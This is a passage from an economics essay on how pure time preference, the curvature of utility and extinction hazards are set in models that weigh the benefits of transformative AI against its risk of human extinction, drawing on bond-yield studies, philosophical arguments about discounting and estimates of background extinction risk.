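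If the Ramsey rule held exactly, that average would be a low estimate of η. The paper puts little weight on the exact figure, and random errors in growth forecasts tend to push such estimates towards zero. Changes in expected growth also explained no more than 10% of the variation in changes in real rates. So growth expectations seem to affect rates, and could therefore distort ρ, but so many other things move rates that nobody can infer from a high rate how much growth investors expect.

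The post drew a bolder conclusion from the level of rates. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and had been below zero in March that year. In autumn 2021 Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%. The post argued that either investors thought transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. In either case, investors in 2022 had not priced in transformative AI, so someone calibrating ρ would have little AI expectation to remove from those rates.

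Rates have risen considerably since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75% and called it the highest in 20 or 25 years. He still thought markets were ruling out growth of 10% or 30% any time soon. But he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5%, and the example above requires them to expect only 3%.

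### Objections to the link

Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, objects that growth also brings better goods. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI leads to products that people would love but cannot buy today, a dollar could be worth more to them in the future, even though they will be richer. They would then save more now, and interest rates would fall.

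Chow and colleagues partly accept this. They cite work by Philip Trammell in which new goods keep the value of an extra dollar high forever, and agree that the prospect of growth would not then raise rates, although the prospect of extinction still would. Decker's objection also affects the rest of the catastrophe model. If new goods keep extra consumption valuable, a modeller has less to correct in ρ but must give up the ceiling on utility implied by an η of 2, and the tolerable risk could be far above 4.3%.

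Another objection is that people can't easily borrow against wealth they only expect to have. Chow and colleagues answer with a model by Iván Werning, in which the Ramsey rule becomes

r = ρ + ηg − m

Here m reflects the extra saving of households that worry about losing their own income. Another percentage point of growth still raises the interest rate by η points, but from a lower level. A modeller who ignores m will infer a ρ that is too low. If AI makes workers more afraid for their jobs, m could rise along with g and offset part of growth's effect on the rate.

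Uncertainty about growth also lowers rates, in a milder version of what partial catastrophes do to safe bonds. If growth varies from year to year with standard deviation s, the rule is roughly

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²s²

For ordinary consumption, s is about 2%, and with η at 2 the last term is 0.08 points. If AI raised s to 10%, the term would be 2 points, enough to cancel the effect of expecting 3% growth instead of 2%. A modeller who overlooked both changes would still get ρ almost exactly right, because the two errors would happen to offset each other.

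One can also reasonably doubt that forecasts of human extinction make anyone save less. In the post, Chow and colleagues say they found essentially no research on how extinction risk affects interest rates. Their best evidence is about how people respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, savings and spending on education rose where a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which typically kills at around 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

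A genetic test result is much more concrete than a forecast about AI, so these studies may be weak evidence of how people respond to talk of extinction. Chow and colleagues add that investors could price in a danger that most households ignore. If investors ignore it too, the danger has no effect on rates, so the modeller has nothing to remove.

### The race for AI wealth

AI could also change interest rates by changing who gets rich. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over work now done by people and that the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives. People therefore have a reason to build up wealth beforehand, regardless of how patient they are, because they want a larger share than their neighbours.

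In the baseline scenarios, where shares are proportional to wealth, one-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition. The rent that capital earns in production does not rise with them, because households accept a lower rent when owning wealth also improves their position when AI arrives. A loan without that advantage must pay more to attract lenders.

The extra 7 to 13 points on a one-year loan would look like extreme impatience to anyone calibrating ρ. Using the return on physical capital instead, as Nordhaus does, would avoid that mistake but could make people seem more patient than they are, because the race would lower that return.

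Maresca has since shown that AI could also push safe rates down. In the model summarized in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), economic growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to nearly zero, and the gap between returns on shares and on safe assets widens from 6 points to more than 20. The gains go to people who own risky assets. Those who buy safe bonds may benefit little or lose their wages, so they save more.

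Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains in their 2023 post, arguing that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices and that growth above 30% could hardly happen without benefiting almost everyone. The first argument is weaker if the wealthy mostly own shares and other people set the price of bonds. The second might hold for 30% growth but not for 3%, which it is easy to imagine leaving most workers behind.

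### Bond yields around AI releases

Economists can check the direction of the effect by looking at how bond yields move after news about AI. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi studied major model releases by five AI companies in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least three weeks.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* extended the study in July 2026 to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, expected general AI to arrive sooner. Around the other 13, yields showed no statistically significant change.

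In the standard model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely, either extinction or an abundance so great that money no longer matters. Bond prices can't show which of these two outcomes investors have in mind, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. With η at 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, these declines would total about 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points.

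Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. One is Maresca's, that the gains from AI go to people who don't set bond prices. Another is that AI makes the rich richer and the rich save more. A third, from Hanno Lustig, writing with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases, which is some evidence against this third explanation.

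The pattern also depends on which releases are included. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) confirms that yields fell around releases of closed models, but finds that they rose by about 0.1 points around releases of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. When both kinds are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

The total also shrinks when researchers count changes over fewer days around each release. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) studies the neutral rate, which is the short-term real rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Its changes over the three days around each of 26 AI releases add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi count changes over as much as six weeks on either side of a release, which captures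 leaks and slow reactions but also much unrelated news.

If AI news has lowered returns by 0.3 points, a modeller infers a ρ of 1.2% when it should be 1.5%, and the tolerable risk drops from 4.3% to 3.9%. If it has lowered them by 2.9 points, the inferred ρ is −1.4% and the catastrophe model gives no finite answer. The smaller correction seems more believable, partly because the larger one comes from a model whose assumptions Andrews and Farboodi themselves call implausible.

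### Why real rates were high in late 2026

The 2.95% yield on ten-year inflation-protected bonds in early December 2026 was about two percentage points above its long-run average. Few analysts would attribute the whole gap to expectations of AI-driven growth. If those expectations did explain all of it, and η were 2, investors would be expecting one extra percentage point of growth, as in the example at the start of this section.

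Reuters columnist Mike Dolan argued in 2026 that the AI boom and rising borrowing costs were closely linked. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies would invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, and thought that hopes for productivity were also raising estimates of the neutral rate. Halperin, too, thought that borrowing to build data centres was probably already pushing rates up. Such borrowing can raise rates even if households expect no change in their own incomes, so a modeller should not convert the resulting rise into consumption growth.

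Economists at the Minneapolis Fed were less convinced that AI investment was having much effect. They said it had drawn resources from other uses, such as housing, without raising total investment. Technology accounted for about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption, and the neutral rate depends more on consumption. The investment firm PIMCO suggested that AI might lower the neutral rate for some years, as anxious households saved more and investors worried less about government debt. There is some historical evidence for the opposite view. Matthew Klein, who writes the newsletter *The Overshoot*, points out that real rates rose during the productivity boom of the 1990s, and from a higher starting point.

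Government debt is the other obvious possible cause. Christensen and Rudebusch list 52 pieces of news about American budgets between 2020 and 2025, most of which pointed to larger deficits. This news explains only about 20% of the roughly one-percentage-point rise in the neutral rate, and they think even that estimate is probably too high. News from the Federal Reserve's meetings explains none of the rise, which they call a puzzle. AI is unlikely to explain the part that came before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. However, their data end in September 2025, and the ten-year real yield rose by 0.9 percentage points between May and December 2026 alone. Nobody has yet convincingly broken down that increase by cause.

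### Three ways to correct ρ

The easiest correction is to use returns from before the AI boom. Nordhaus's 5.5% return dates from 2007, when few investors were probably thinking about transformative AI. But every period has its own distortions. The 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT was released, and with growth of 2% and an η of 2 it implies a ρ of −3.3%. Old returns also don't reflect any later change in people's patience, so a modeller who uses them to estimate preferences in 2026 has to assume that patience hasn't changed.

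A second possibility is to keep current returns and replace the historical growth trend with a survey of what people expect. In the opening example, a survey result of 3% gives the correct ρ, 7.5% − 6% = 1.5%. The method works less well when people disagree or are unsure, because a bond's price depends on the whole range of possibilities and a survey usually reports only one number.

Suppose investors see a 90% chance that growth stays at 2% for the next decade and a 10% chance that AI raises it to 12%. The average is 3%. With a true ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, a safe ten-year bond would yield about 6.4%, less than the 7.5% that certain growth of 3% would produce, because a dollar is worth little to people in the boom. The modeller's mistake then depends on what the survey asks:

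- If it reports the most likely growth rate, 2%, the inferred ρ is 2.4% and the tolerable risk is 5.2%.
- If it reports the average, 3%, the inferred ρ is 0.4% and the tolerable risk is below 2%.

Neither gives the right ρ. Surveying forecasters for their probabilities would give a better estimate, but their beliefs may differ from those of the investors who set prices. Growth surveys also don't cover extinction, so any extinction hazard that investors have priced in would remain in ρ.

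The most ambitious approach is to estimate beliefs and preferences together, using bonds of different maturities. Impatience, if constant, affects every future year equally, whereas AI affects rates only from the time investors expect it to arrive. If investors expected no change for ten years and a transformation after that, rates for lending within the first decade would give ρ + ηg without AI, and the extra return on lending in later years would measure the effect of AI.

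This would separate the effect of AI from that of impatience, but it would not show what investors believed about AI. If the later rates were four points higher, investors could have an η of 2 and expect two extra points of growth, have an η of 1 and expect four, or expect no extra growth but a 4% yearly chance of extinction. Comparing two assets that pay out on the same date helps a little. Extinction and unlimited abundance make both worthless, so the ratio of their prices depends only on outcomes in which money still matters. Andrews and Farboodi compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones. The ratio changed around the time of AI releases, so changing fears of extinction or hopes of abundance could not fully explain the fall in yields.

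Joint estimation also requires a model of who owns which assets and who gains from AI. AI raises safe rates in one of Maresca's two models and lowers them in the other, so the estimate of ρ would depend on which model is more accurate. Until economists can settle that, an older return on capital, paired with growth forecasts from the same period, is probably the safest choice. It will have errors too, but investors' views about AI are unlikely to cause them.

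## Choosing the parameters on ethical grounds

An economist who chooses ρ and η on ethical grounds can ignore bond yields. They first set ρ by deciding whether a later date is, by itself, a reason to give someone's welfare less weight. They then set η by deciding how much more an extra dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. Finally, they work out what the two values would require in practice and revise them if the result is unacceptable.

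According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, the economist Tjalling Koopmans thought it foolish to treat any ethical principle as sacred before testing it, because nobody can know in advance what it will demand over many generations.

### The case for zero

The main argument for a ρ of zero is that a person's date of birth cannot make their happiness matter less. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which someone exists cannot affect the value of their happiness "from a universal point of view". Ramsey, in the 1928 paper behind the Ramsey rule, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, ask readers to compare two lives that are identical except for their dates of birth. At a ρ of 2%, one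 death today counts as much as 22,000 deaths in 500 years.

Nordhaus blamed Stern's near-zero ρ on the British utilitarian tradition. But the philosopher Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the twentieth century, also saw no grounds for discounting future well-being. (Mogensen's δ is ρ.)

A positive ρ can also lead a planner to prefer an outcome that is better for nobody. Greaves describes a woman, Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly happier living later, and the date makes no difference to anyone else. A planner with a ρ of 2% would still prefer the earlier life unless the later one were more than seven times as good.

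Discounting also raises a problem about the past. If a 2% annual rate applies to the past as well as the future, deaths a century ago were about seven times worse than deaths today. If it applies only to the future, planners will make choices they know they will regret. A planner in 2026 prefers one unit of welfare in 2076 to two units in 2126. By 2126 neither date is in the future, so both count equally and the planner wishes they had chosen the two units. Greaves thinks this regret is less serious than making a plan that one will later try to reverse, and this is probably the weakest of these arguments.

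Derek Parfit rejected six common arguments for discounting in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Several appeal to things that usually come with the passage of time, such as rising wealth or growing uncertainty, which a planner can account for directly. People in 2150 may be richer on average, but some will be poor, and a discount applied to everyone alive that year would also reduce the weight given to the poor.

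Ramsey was less strict about discounting in private. In an after-dinner talk before the 1928 paper, he said that the world would one day cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this "at compound interest is almost nothing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* leaves open whether he had changed his mind by 1928 or was only presenting a more respectable view for a journal.

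### Duties to people closer in time

Most people think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, without believing that strangers matter less. Mogensen uses this to argue for a positive ρ. The next generation includes our children, nieces and nephews, and the one after that includes our grandchildren. Our ties weaken with each generation, and so does the partiality we may show. The present generation may therefore give each later generation less weight than the one before. Stern himself said that this argument "has some traction".

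The argument does not include a rate, but if concern halved with each generation and a generation lasted 30 years, ρ would be 2.3%. That is higher than the 1.5% that Nordhaus used in 2007.

Any one person's descendants will be a small part of the population in 2150. The rest will be strangers to that person, as will most people in 2100. Mogensen answers that some decisions belong to humanity as a whole, and that all future people will be humanity's descendants rather than strangers to it. That answer suits a global treaty on AI better than a decision by one company.

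Parfit allowed some discounting for kinship but denied that kinship could justify a fixed rate on every kind of effect. He thought that special ties make no difference to whether one should inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies that people would have a much stronger reason not to divert a runaway trolley onto their own child than onto a stranger. That is plausible, but it shows only that parents have extra reason to spare their children, not that they may endanger strangers to make their children richer.

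Parfit also objected that a kinship discount rate would have to decline over time. It would be odd to care less about a remote descendant than about a stranger alive today, so the weight on later generations has to stop falling at some point. Suppose the weight halves every 30 years until it is a tenth of the weight on people now. It reaches that level after about a century, and ρ is zero from then on. Someone who accepts the kinship argument can therefore discount the next few generations and still give people in the year 3000 the same weight as people in 2200.

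Beard and Kaczmarek start from the fact that people can help later generations but not earlier ones. People alive now can get help only from each other, while people in 2100 can also get help from us and from everyone in between. They compare this to two collapsed mineshafts joined by a tunnel that rescuers can pass through in only one direction. If everyone should receive a fair share of care, rescuers in the first shaft should favour the miners trapped there, because those miners have fewer possible helpers.

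This gives little reason to discount the harm of extinction, since people in 2100 cannot rescue themselves from a catastrophe in 2030 that prevents them from being born. Beard and Kaczmarek agree that extinction is a special case, and argue that a positive ρ would only slightly weaken the duty to prevent it. In the running model, however, with η at 2 and no AI, raising ρ from 0.1% to 2% cuts the value of humanity's future from about 6,950 years of today's consumption to 325.

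### How much one generation should give up

Arrow thought it reasonable to demand equal treatment of generations, but rejected the demand because of the sacrifice it would require. He imagined an investment that is available only to the present generation and pays a small return every year forever. Each dollar invested reduces the present generation's welfare by a finite amount but benefits infinitely many later generations, so without discounting the total benefit has no limit. Equal treatment would therefore require the present generation to give up more as long as it has any income left. In a passage quoted by Beard and Kaczmarek, Arrow called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

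The savings-rate formula used against Stern gives a milder version. When ρ is zero, the formula reduces to s = 1/η, so Cline's η of 1.5 implies saving 67% of income. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no country saves that much, although China has saved 40–45%.

Greaves finds Arrow's complaint more compelling than the common one that utilitarianism asks the rich to give nearly everything to the poor, because here the people making the sacrifice are poorer than those who will benefit. But a planner who objects to taking from the poor to give to the rich should have a high η, which lowers the savings rate without changing ρ. With an η of 3 the rate falls to 33%, and technical progress lowers it further, as it does with Stern's parameters. Arrow's argument is therefore a good objection to combining a low ρ with a low η, but not to a low ρ by itself.

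Raising η does not help when the sacrifice prevents extinction. In the running model, with ρ at 0.1% and η at 2, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about 7 units of utility, while a year of life at today's consumption is worth 6. The planner would therefore put everyone through a year worse than being dead for that reduction. The same is true with η at 1 or 3. With ρ at 2% and η at 2, the planner would still give up about a quarter of one year's consumption.

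One response is to keep ρ at zero and limit the required sacrifice separately. Greaves reports an argument by Parfit and others that we can consider future welfare equally valuable without being committed to maximizing total value. A planner could use a ρ of zero to judge which outcome is best, then apply a rule about how much anyone must give up to achieve it. A high ρ is a clumsy substitute for such a rule because it gives future people little weight even when helping them would require almost no sacrifice.

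Jones's model has no such limit, so the better option is always the one with higher expected welfare. But refusing AI causes little hardship in that model, because the income of a generation that refuses it still grows by 2% a year.

### From a leaky bucket to η

The redistribution test that Stern and Taylor used against Nordhaus can also be used in reverse, to derive a value for η from the loss one finds acceptable. In a version that the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in 1970, some of the money is lost on its way from a richer person to a poorer one, as if carried in a leaky bucket. Greaves works through an example with incomes of £50,000 and £20,000 a year.

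The richer person has 2.5 times as much, so a transfer that loses a fraction L breaks even when (1 − L) × 2.5^η = 1, which gives

η = −ln(1 − L)/ln 2.5

Someone who would accept a loss of up to 60% has an η of 0.916/0.916 = 1. Other answers give other values:

| Largest acceptable loss | η |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.56 |
| 55% | 0.87 |
| 60% | 1 |
| 65% | 1.15 |
| 80% | 1.76 |
| 84% | 2 |

With these incomes, a person's utility is bounded if they would accept a loss of more than 60% from the leaking bucket, and unbounded otherwise. Few people's intuitions can be precise enough to distinguish a 55% loss from a 65% one.

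The formula also assumes that η is the same at every level of income. Someone who accepts a 60% loss between these two people must accept a 99% loss if the richer person has 100 times as much as the poorer one. Many people would refuse, so no single η would describe their view. AI models require such extreme comparisons. After fifty years of 10% growth, people would be 148 times richer than we are, and with an η of 2, an extra dollar would be worth about 22,000 times less to them than to us.

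Other methods of choosing η give different values. A planner with a ρ of zero who thinks a generation should save at most a quarter of its income needs an η of at least 4, by the formula s = 1/η. Greaves reports that attempts to derive η from principles about envy and solidarity have produced 1, 2 and infinity, where infinity means caring only about the worst-off. Economists have also inferred η from British income tax by assuming that the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of utility. They got 1.97 for 1973–74 and 1.3–1.4 for the late 1990s. Stern rejects this kind of inference from government decisions.

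### When the welfare sum is infinite

Total welfare in a catastrophe model may not be finite. When η is below 1, utility eventually grows at a rate of (1 − η)g, while discounting shrinks it at rate ρ. The sum is finite only if

ρ > (1 − η)g

When η is 1 or more, any positive ρ keeps total utility finite. If ρ is exactly zero, the total is infinite for every η in the running model, because a good life continues forever and its later years are not discounted.

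Growiec and Prettner run into this problem in their grid. With η at 0.7 and growth of 1.75% without AI, ρ has to exceed 0.3 × 1.75% = 0.525%, so their lowest value, 0.2%, is too small. If AI raised growth to 5%, ρ would have to exceed 1.5%. The table gives their results for 5% growth and an η of 0.7.

| | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Not defined | Anything short of certainty | 40% |
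| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Never | After 144 years | After 62 years |

At 0.2%, welfare is infinite both with a risky AI and without AI, so the planner cannot rank the two. At 1%, only welfare with AI is infinite, so a 99% chance of immediate extinction seems worth taking. In the second row, the AI brings fast growth and then certainly kills everyone on a known date. Welfare with that AI is finite, so at 0.2% the planner always prefers the infinite welfare without it. Small changes in ρ thus produce opposite recommendations because they change which welfare totals are infinite, not for any ethical reason.

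Koopmans, and later Peter Diamond, showed that the difficulty remains even if welfare isn't added up across generations. Suppose a planner scores every infinite sequence of generations. The score should change only slightly when welfare changes slightly, and it should rise if some generation gains and none loses. No score can meet both conditions and also treat all generations equally. Arrow considered this a "crushing answer" to anyone who wanted a ρ of zero.

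Chichilnisky and colleagues think Koopmans meant the result to apply to one consumer's plans, not to ethics. Another reply is to give up the first condition. The most practical reply, which Greaves takes from the economist Partha Dasgupta, is that even an absurdly small ρ, such as 10^−100 % a year, satisfies the theorem, so the theorem gives no reason to choose 2%.

Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker proposed comparing totals up to each date instead of infinite sums. Under this "overtaking criterion", one option is better than another if, from some date on, its total so far is always at least as high. In the running model with ρ at zero and η at 2, a perfectly safe AI ends up 40 units ahead of no AI and stays there. If the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, its expected total loses 0.07 units a year relative to no AI, and the lead is gone after about 570 years. With a one-in-a-billion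 risk, the lead is gone after 5.7 billion years, so the planner rejects every risk because of years that may never come. With η at 0.7, the criterion instead accepts any risk short of certainty.

There may also be no best option under the criterion. The standard example is a cake of fixed size shared among infinitely many generations. Any uneven division can be improved by making it more even, but a completely even division gives every generation nothing.

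A finite horizon avoids infinity by ignoring everything after a chosen year. The tolerable risk then depends on that year, as it did on ρ before. With ρ at zero and η at 2, the tolerable risk is 4.8% with a 100-year horizon, almost the same as the baseline. It falls to 0.6% with a 1,000-year horizon and 0.06% with a 10,000-year one. The planner must also decide how much to leave behind in case the world continues past the horizon, which means considering the years the horizon was supposed to exclude.

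Chichilnisky and colleagues prefer to weight each generation by the probability that it will exist, as Stern did. They show that total weighted utility is then finite if utility has upper and lower limits and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With an η of 0.7, utility has no upper limit, so at 30% growth the extinction hazard would have to exceed 9% a year to keep the total finite. Whether the second condition holds is an empirical question, so a planner can't assume a higher hazard just to make the total finite. The condition fails in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where humanity has a 65% chance of surviving forever and the expected number of people is therefore infinite.

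### Ethical rates in AI models

Ethical arguments support a range of values for both ρ and η. An impartial planner sets ρ at zero, perhaps adding an extinction hazard, while one who discounts for kinship might start above 2%. Reasonable answers to the leaky-bucket thought experiment imply an η from about 0.5 to 2, and concerns about saving can push it higher.

None of the main published AI models bases its ρ on an ethical argument, although Growiec and Prettner mention a ρ of zero. They note that a future without extinction would then have infinite value, making it better than any future that ends.

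An extension of Jones's model on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, tests lower discount rates and allows society to pause before using AI. Suppose AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a six-month pause would cut that risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. A lower discount rate also makes much longer pauses worthwhile, but the author later found an error in those calculations, so the published lengths are unreliable.

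The running model gives a similar result for ρ even with η at 2. Suppose a six-month pause lowers the one-off risk from 1% to 0.95%. At a ρ of 2%, the delay costs 0.33 years of today's consumption and the added safety is worth only 0.20, so the planner should go ahead immediately. At a ρ of 0.5%, the median in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, the delay costs 0.38 and the added safety is worth 0.73, so the planner should wait.

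## Counting the risk of extinction once

If the extinction hazard is a constant h, humanity survives to year t with probability e^(−ht). The hazard therefore acts like extra pure time preference and raises the effective discount rate from ρ to ρ + h. One unit of welfare a year for as long as humanity lasts is then worth 1/(ρ + h).

When ρ is zero, that sum is 1/h, the expected number of years humanity has left. Stern's 0.1% is entirely a hazard rate, so it corresponds to an expected 1,000 more years.

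### How large the hazard is

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk of human extinction from natural causes alone. There are no past human extinctions to count, so they asked which annual risks would make our survival so far implausibly lucky. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. The chance of surviving that long is about one in a million if the annual risk is 1 in 14,000, and one in ten if it is 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving that long corresponds to an annual risk of 1 in 870,000.

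Stern's 0.1% is 870 times that last figure. If natural extinction risk had been 0.1% a year, our species would have had roughly a one in 10^87 chance of surviving 200,000 years. Nearly all of Stern's hazard must therefore come from human-made dangers.

Only a species with a long history could produce scientists to study it, so a long record of survival may be weak evidence that the risk is low. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that correcting for this bias raises their limits by less than a factor of two if the ability to do science arises by chance in a single step. The bias is severe only if that ability takes a nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report Baum's concern that ancient threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation, so our ancestors' record may be too reassuring.

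The only estimates of extinction risk from human causes are judgments. Growiec and Prettner quote the average Metaculus forecast from March 2026 and a 2020 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. The table converts both to a constant yearly hazard.

| Source | Total risk | Yearly hazard | Yearly hazard without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, nature only | | below about 0.0001% | the same |
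| Metaculus (includes near-extinction) | 5% by 2100 | 0.07% | 0.03% |
| Stern | about 10% a century | 0.1% | not separated |
| Ord | 17% by 2100 | 0.2% | 0.09% |

Metaculus forecasters may be too optimistic, since no one would be left to score their forecasts if humanity went extinct. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. That answer has no date, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate.

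An AI catastrophe model should take its background hazard from the last column. A modeller who used Ord's full 0.2% and then added a separate probability that AI kills everyone would count the danger from AI twice.

The choice among these estimates makes little difference when ρ is 2%, since even Ord's full figure only reduces the value of a constant stream of welfare from 50 years' worth to 45. If ρ is zero, that value depends almost entirely on the estimate used, because humanity has about 440 more years under Ord's figure and at least 870,000 under the natural limit.

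### The double count

Double counting can also happen through ρ itself. Suppose a modeller infers a ρ of 2% from market returns, but only 1% is savers' pure time preference. The other 1% is their fear of extinction, which raises returns in the same way. If the modeller then adds an extinction hazard of 1%, the effective rate becomes 3% when it should be 2%. A constant stream of welfare is then worth 33 years of welfare instead of 50, a third less than it should be.

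If the correct effective rate is R, counting a hazard h a second time removes a share h/(R + h) of the future's value. The share is largest when R consists only of the hazard. Someone who mistakes Stern's 0.1% for pure time preference and adds another 0.1% for extinction reduces the value of the future from 1,000 years to 500. Double-counting a small hazard in a prescriptive model with a low ρ can therefore cause a larger proportional error than double-counting a hazard ten times the size in a descriptive one.

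Adding 1% for extinction risk to a market discount rate counts the risk twice only if savers already fear extinction, which can't be determined from interest rates alone. If savers ignore the danger, adding 1% is correct.

### Why the type of hazard matters

The size and direction of the error depend on where the danger comes from. The next table uses the running model with η at 2 and v at 6. In each row the modeller infers a ρ of 2%, half of which reflects fear of extinction.

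| What savers fear | Correct tolerable risk | With the double count |
|---|---|---|
| The one-off gamble of adopting AI | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Dangers that exist with or without AI | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| Dangers that AI would end | 53% | 38% |

In the first row, the model already includes the danger as p, so the correct ρ is 1%. Leaving it at 2% is a double count even though the modeller has added no explicit hazard, and it makes the planner too willing to gamble. (With η at 1 the error goes the other way, lowering the tolerable risk from 50% to 36%.)

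A background danger such as nuclear war belongs in both the scenario with AI and the scenario without it. Counting it twice in each removes about a third of welfare from both, so the losses nearly cancel and the tolerable risk rises only from 4.9% to 5.5%. The losses do not cancel when the modeller compares the future with consumption given up today. Cutting the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.34 years of current consumption if the modeller counts the background danger once, but 0.23 years if the modeller counts it twice.

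The last row assumes that AI, if it does not kill everyone at once, would end a 1% yearly extinction hazard from other causes, perhaps by preventing wars and pandemics. The benefits of AI then include protection from that hazard. Welfare is 325 without AI and 691 with it, so a planner would accept a risk of 53%. The double count misses some of this benefit because it continues to discount at 2% after the hazard has gone. Including the hazard only in ρ is worse, because the model then treats it as impatience, which no policy can reduce, and the tolerable risk drops to 4.9%.

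The 53% is not a realistic estimate, because it requires a background hazard more than ten times Ord's figure for all non-AI causes and an AI that removes all of it. But it shows why ρ should never include a hazard that policy can change.

### How to find a double count in a paper

1. Read the definition of ρ. Authors sometimes include natural disasters, personal mortality or fear of extinction along with impatience.
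2. Find out where the number came from. A ρ fitted to interest rates includes any hazard that savers expected, and Stern's 0.1% is nothing but a hazard. The British Treasury's 0.5% for pure time preference excludes catastrophe, but someone who borrows its combined 1.5% has included it.
3. Look for another survival term, such as a yearly hazard, a survival probability that multiplies utility, or a one-off chance that everyone dies.
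4. Check whether both terms cover the same danger. Asteroids in ρ and AI in the hazard do not overlap.
5. Check whether any choice in the model changes the hazard. If so, take that hazard out of ρ.
6. Run the model again with a lower ρ and see whether the recommendation changes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner pass most of these tests. Their ρ can include natural risk, but they model human-made risk separately, so the definitions don't overlap. However, their 2% is a conventional value from macroeconomics, and it already includes some human-made risk if it reflects the behaviour of savers who feared nuclear war. Even so, counting the simulation's present hazard of about 0.1% twice would lower the value of a constant stream by only about 5%.

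The problem is potentially larger in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Growiec and Prettner multiply future utility by the probability of survival, although their ρ may already include fear of extinction. In one of their scenarios, the hazard rises towards a ceiling as AI makes the economy richer. With η at 1 and growth of 30%, the highest ceiling the planner accepts is about 1.1% a year if ρ is 1%, and 1.7% if ρ is 3%. If fear of AI accounted for two of the three percentage points in their usual ρ, which they don't claim, the planner would accept a ceiling more than 50% higher than it should.

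### Does fear of extinction discourage prevention?

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner ask how a risk of extinction affects impatience. They leave out every other reason for discounting except each person's own yearly risk of dying, m, which they add to the extinction hazard, h. A person who cares only about their own life discounts at m + h, since it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or with everyone else. If m is 1% and h is 0.1%, they discount at 1.1% a year.

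Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can count births as offsetting deaths. If the population is constant, a new person replaces each one who dies, so the individual death rate m drops out and the discount rate is only 0.1%. The same rate applies to a planner who counts everyone's welfare. Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary case, in which births offset deaths only partly because a child carries half of each parent's genes. The extinction risk h stays in the discount rate in all three cases, because having more children doesn't protect a family against the extinction of the species.

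News that extinction is more likely should therefore make people more impatient, and by at least as much as equally bad news about their own health. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who acknowledge the danger will have less reason to invest in preventing it. They suggest that this helps explain why governments spend so little on reducing catastrophic risks.

In this model, a higher hazard makes people more impatient, but it does not necessarily make prevention less attractive. Suppose ρ is 1% and the hazard rises from 1% to 2%. The value of the future, treated as a constant stream of welfare, falls from 50 years of welfare to 33. The table shows the value of various safety measures in the same unit.

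| Measure | Hazard of 1% | Hazard of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut this year's risk by one percentage point | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Remove this year's risk entirely | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Cut the hazard by one percentage point for good | 50 | 17 |
| Halve the hazard for good | 17 | 17 |
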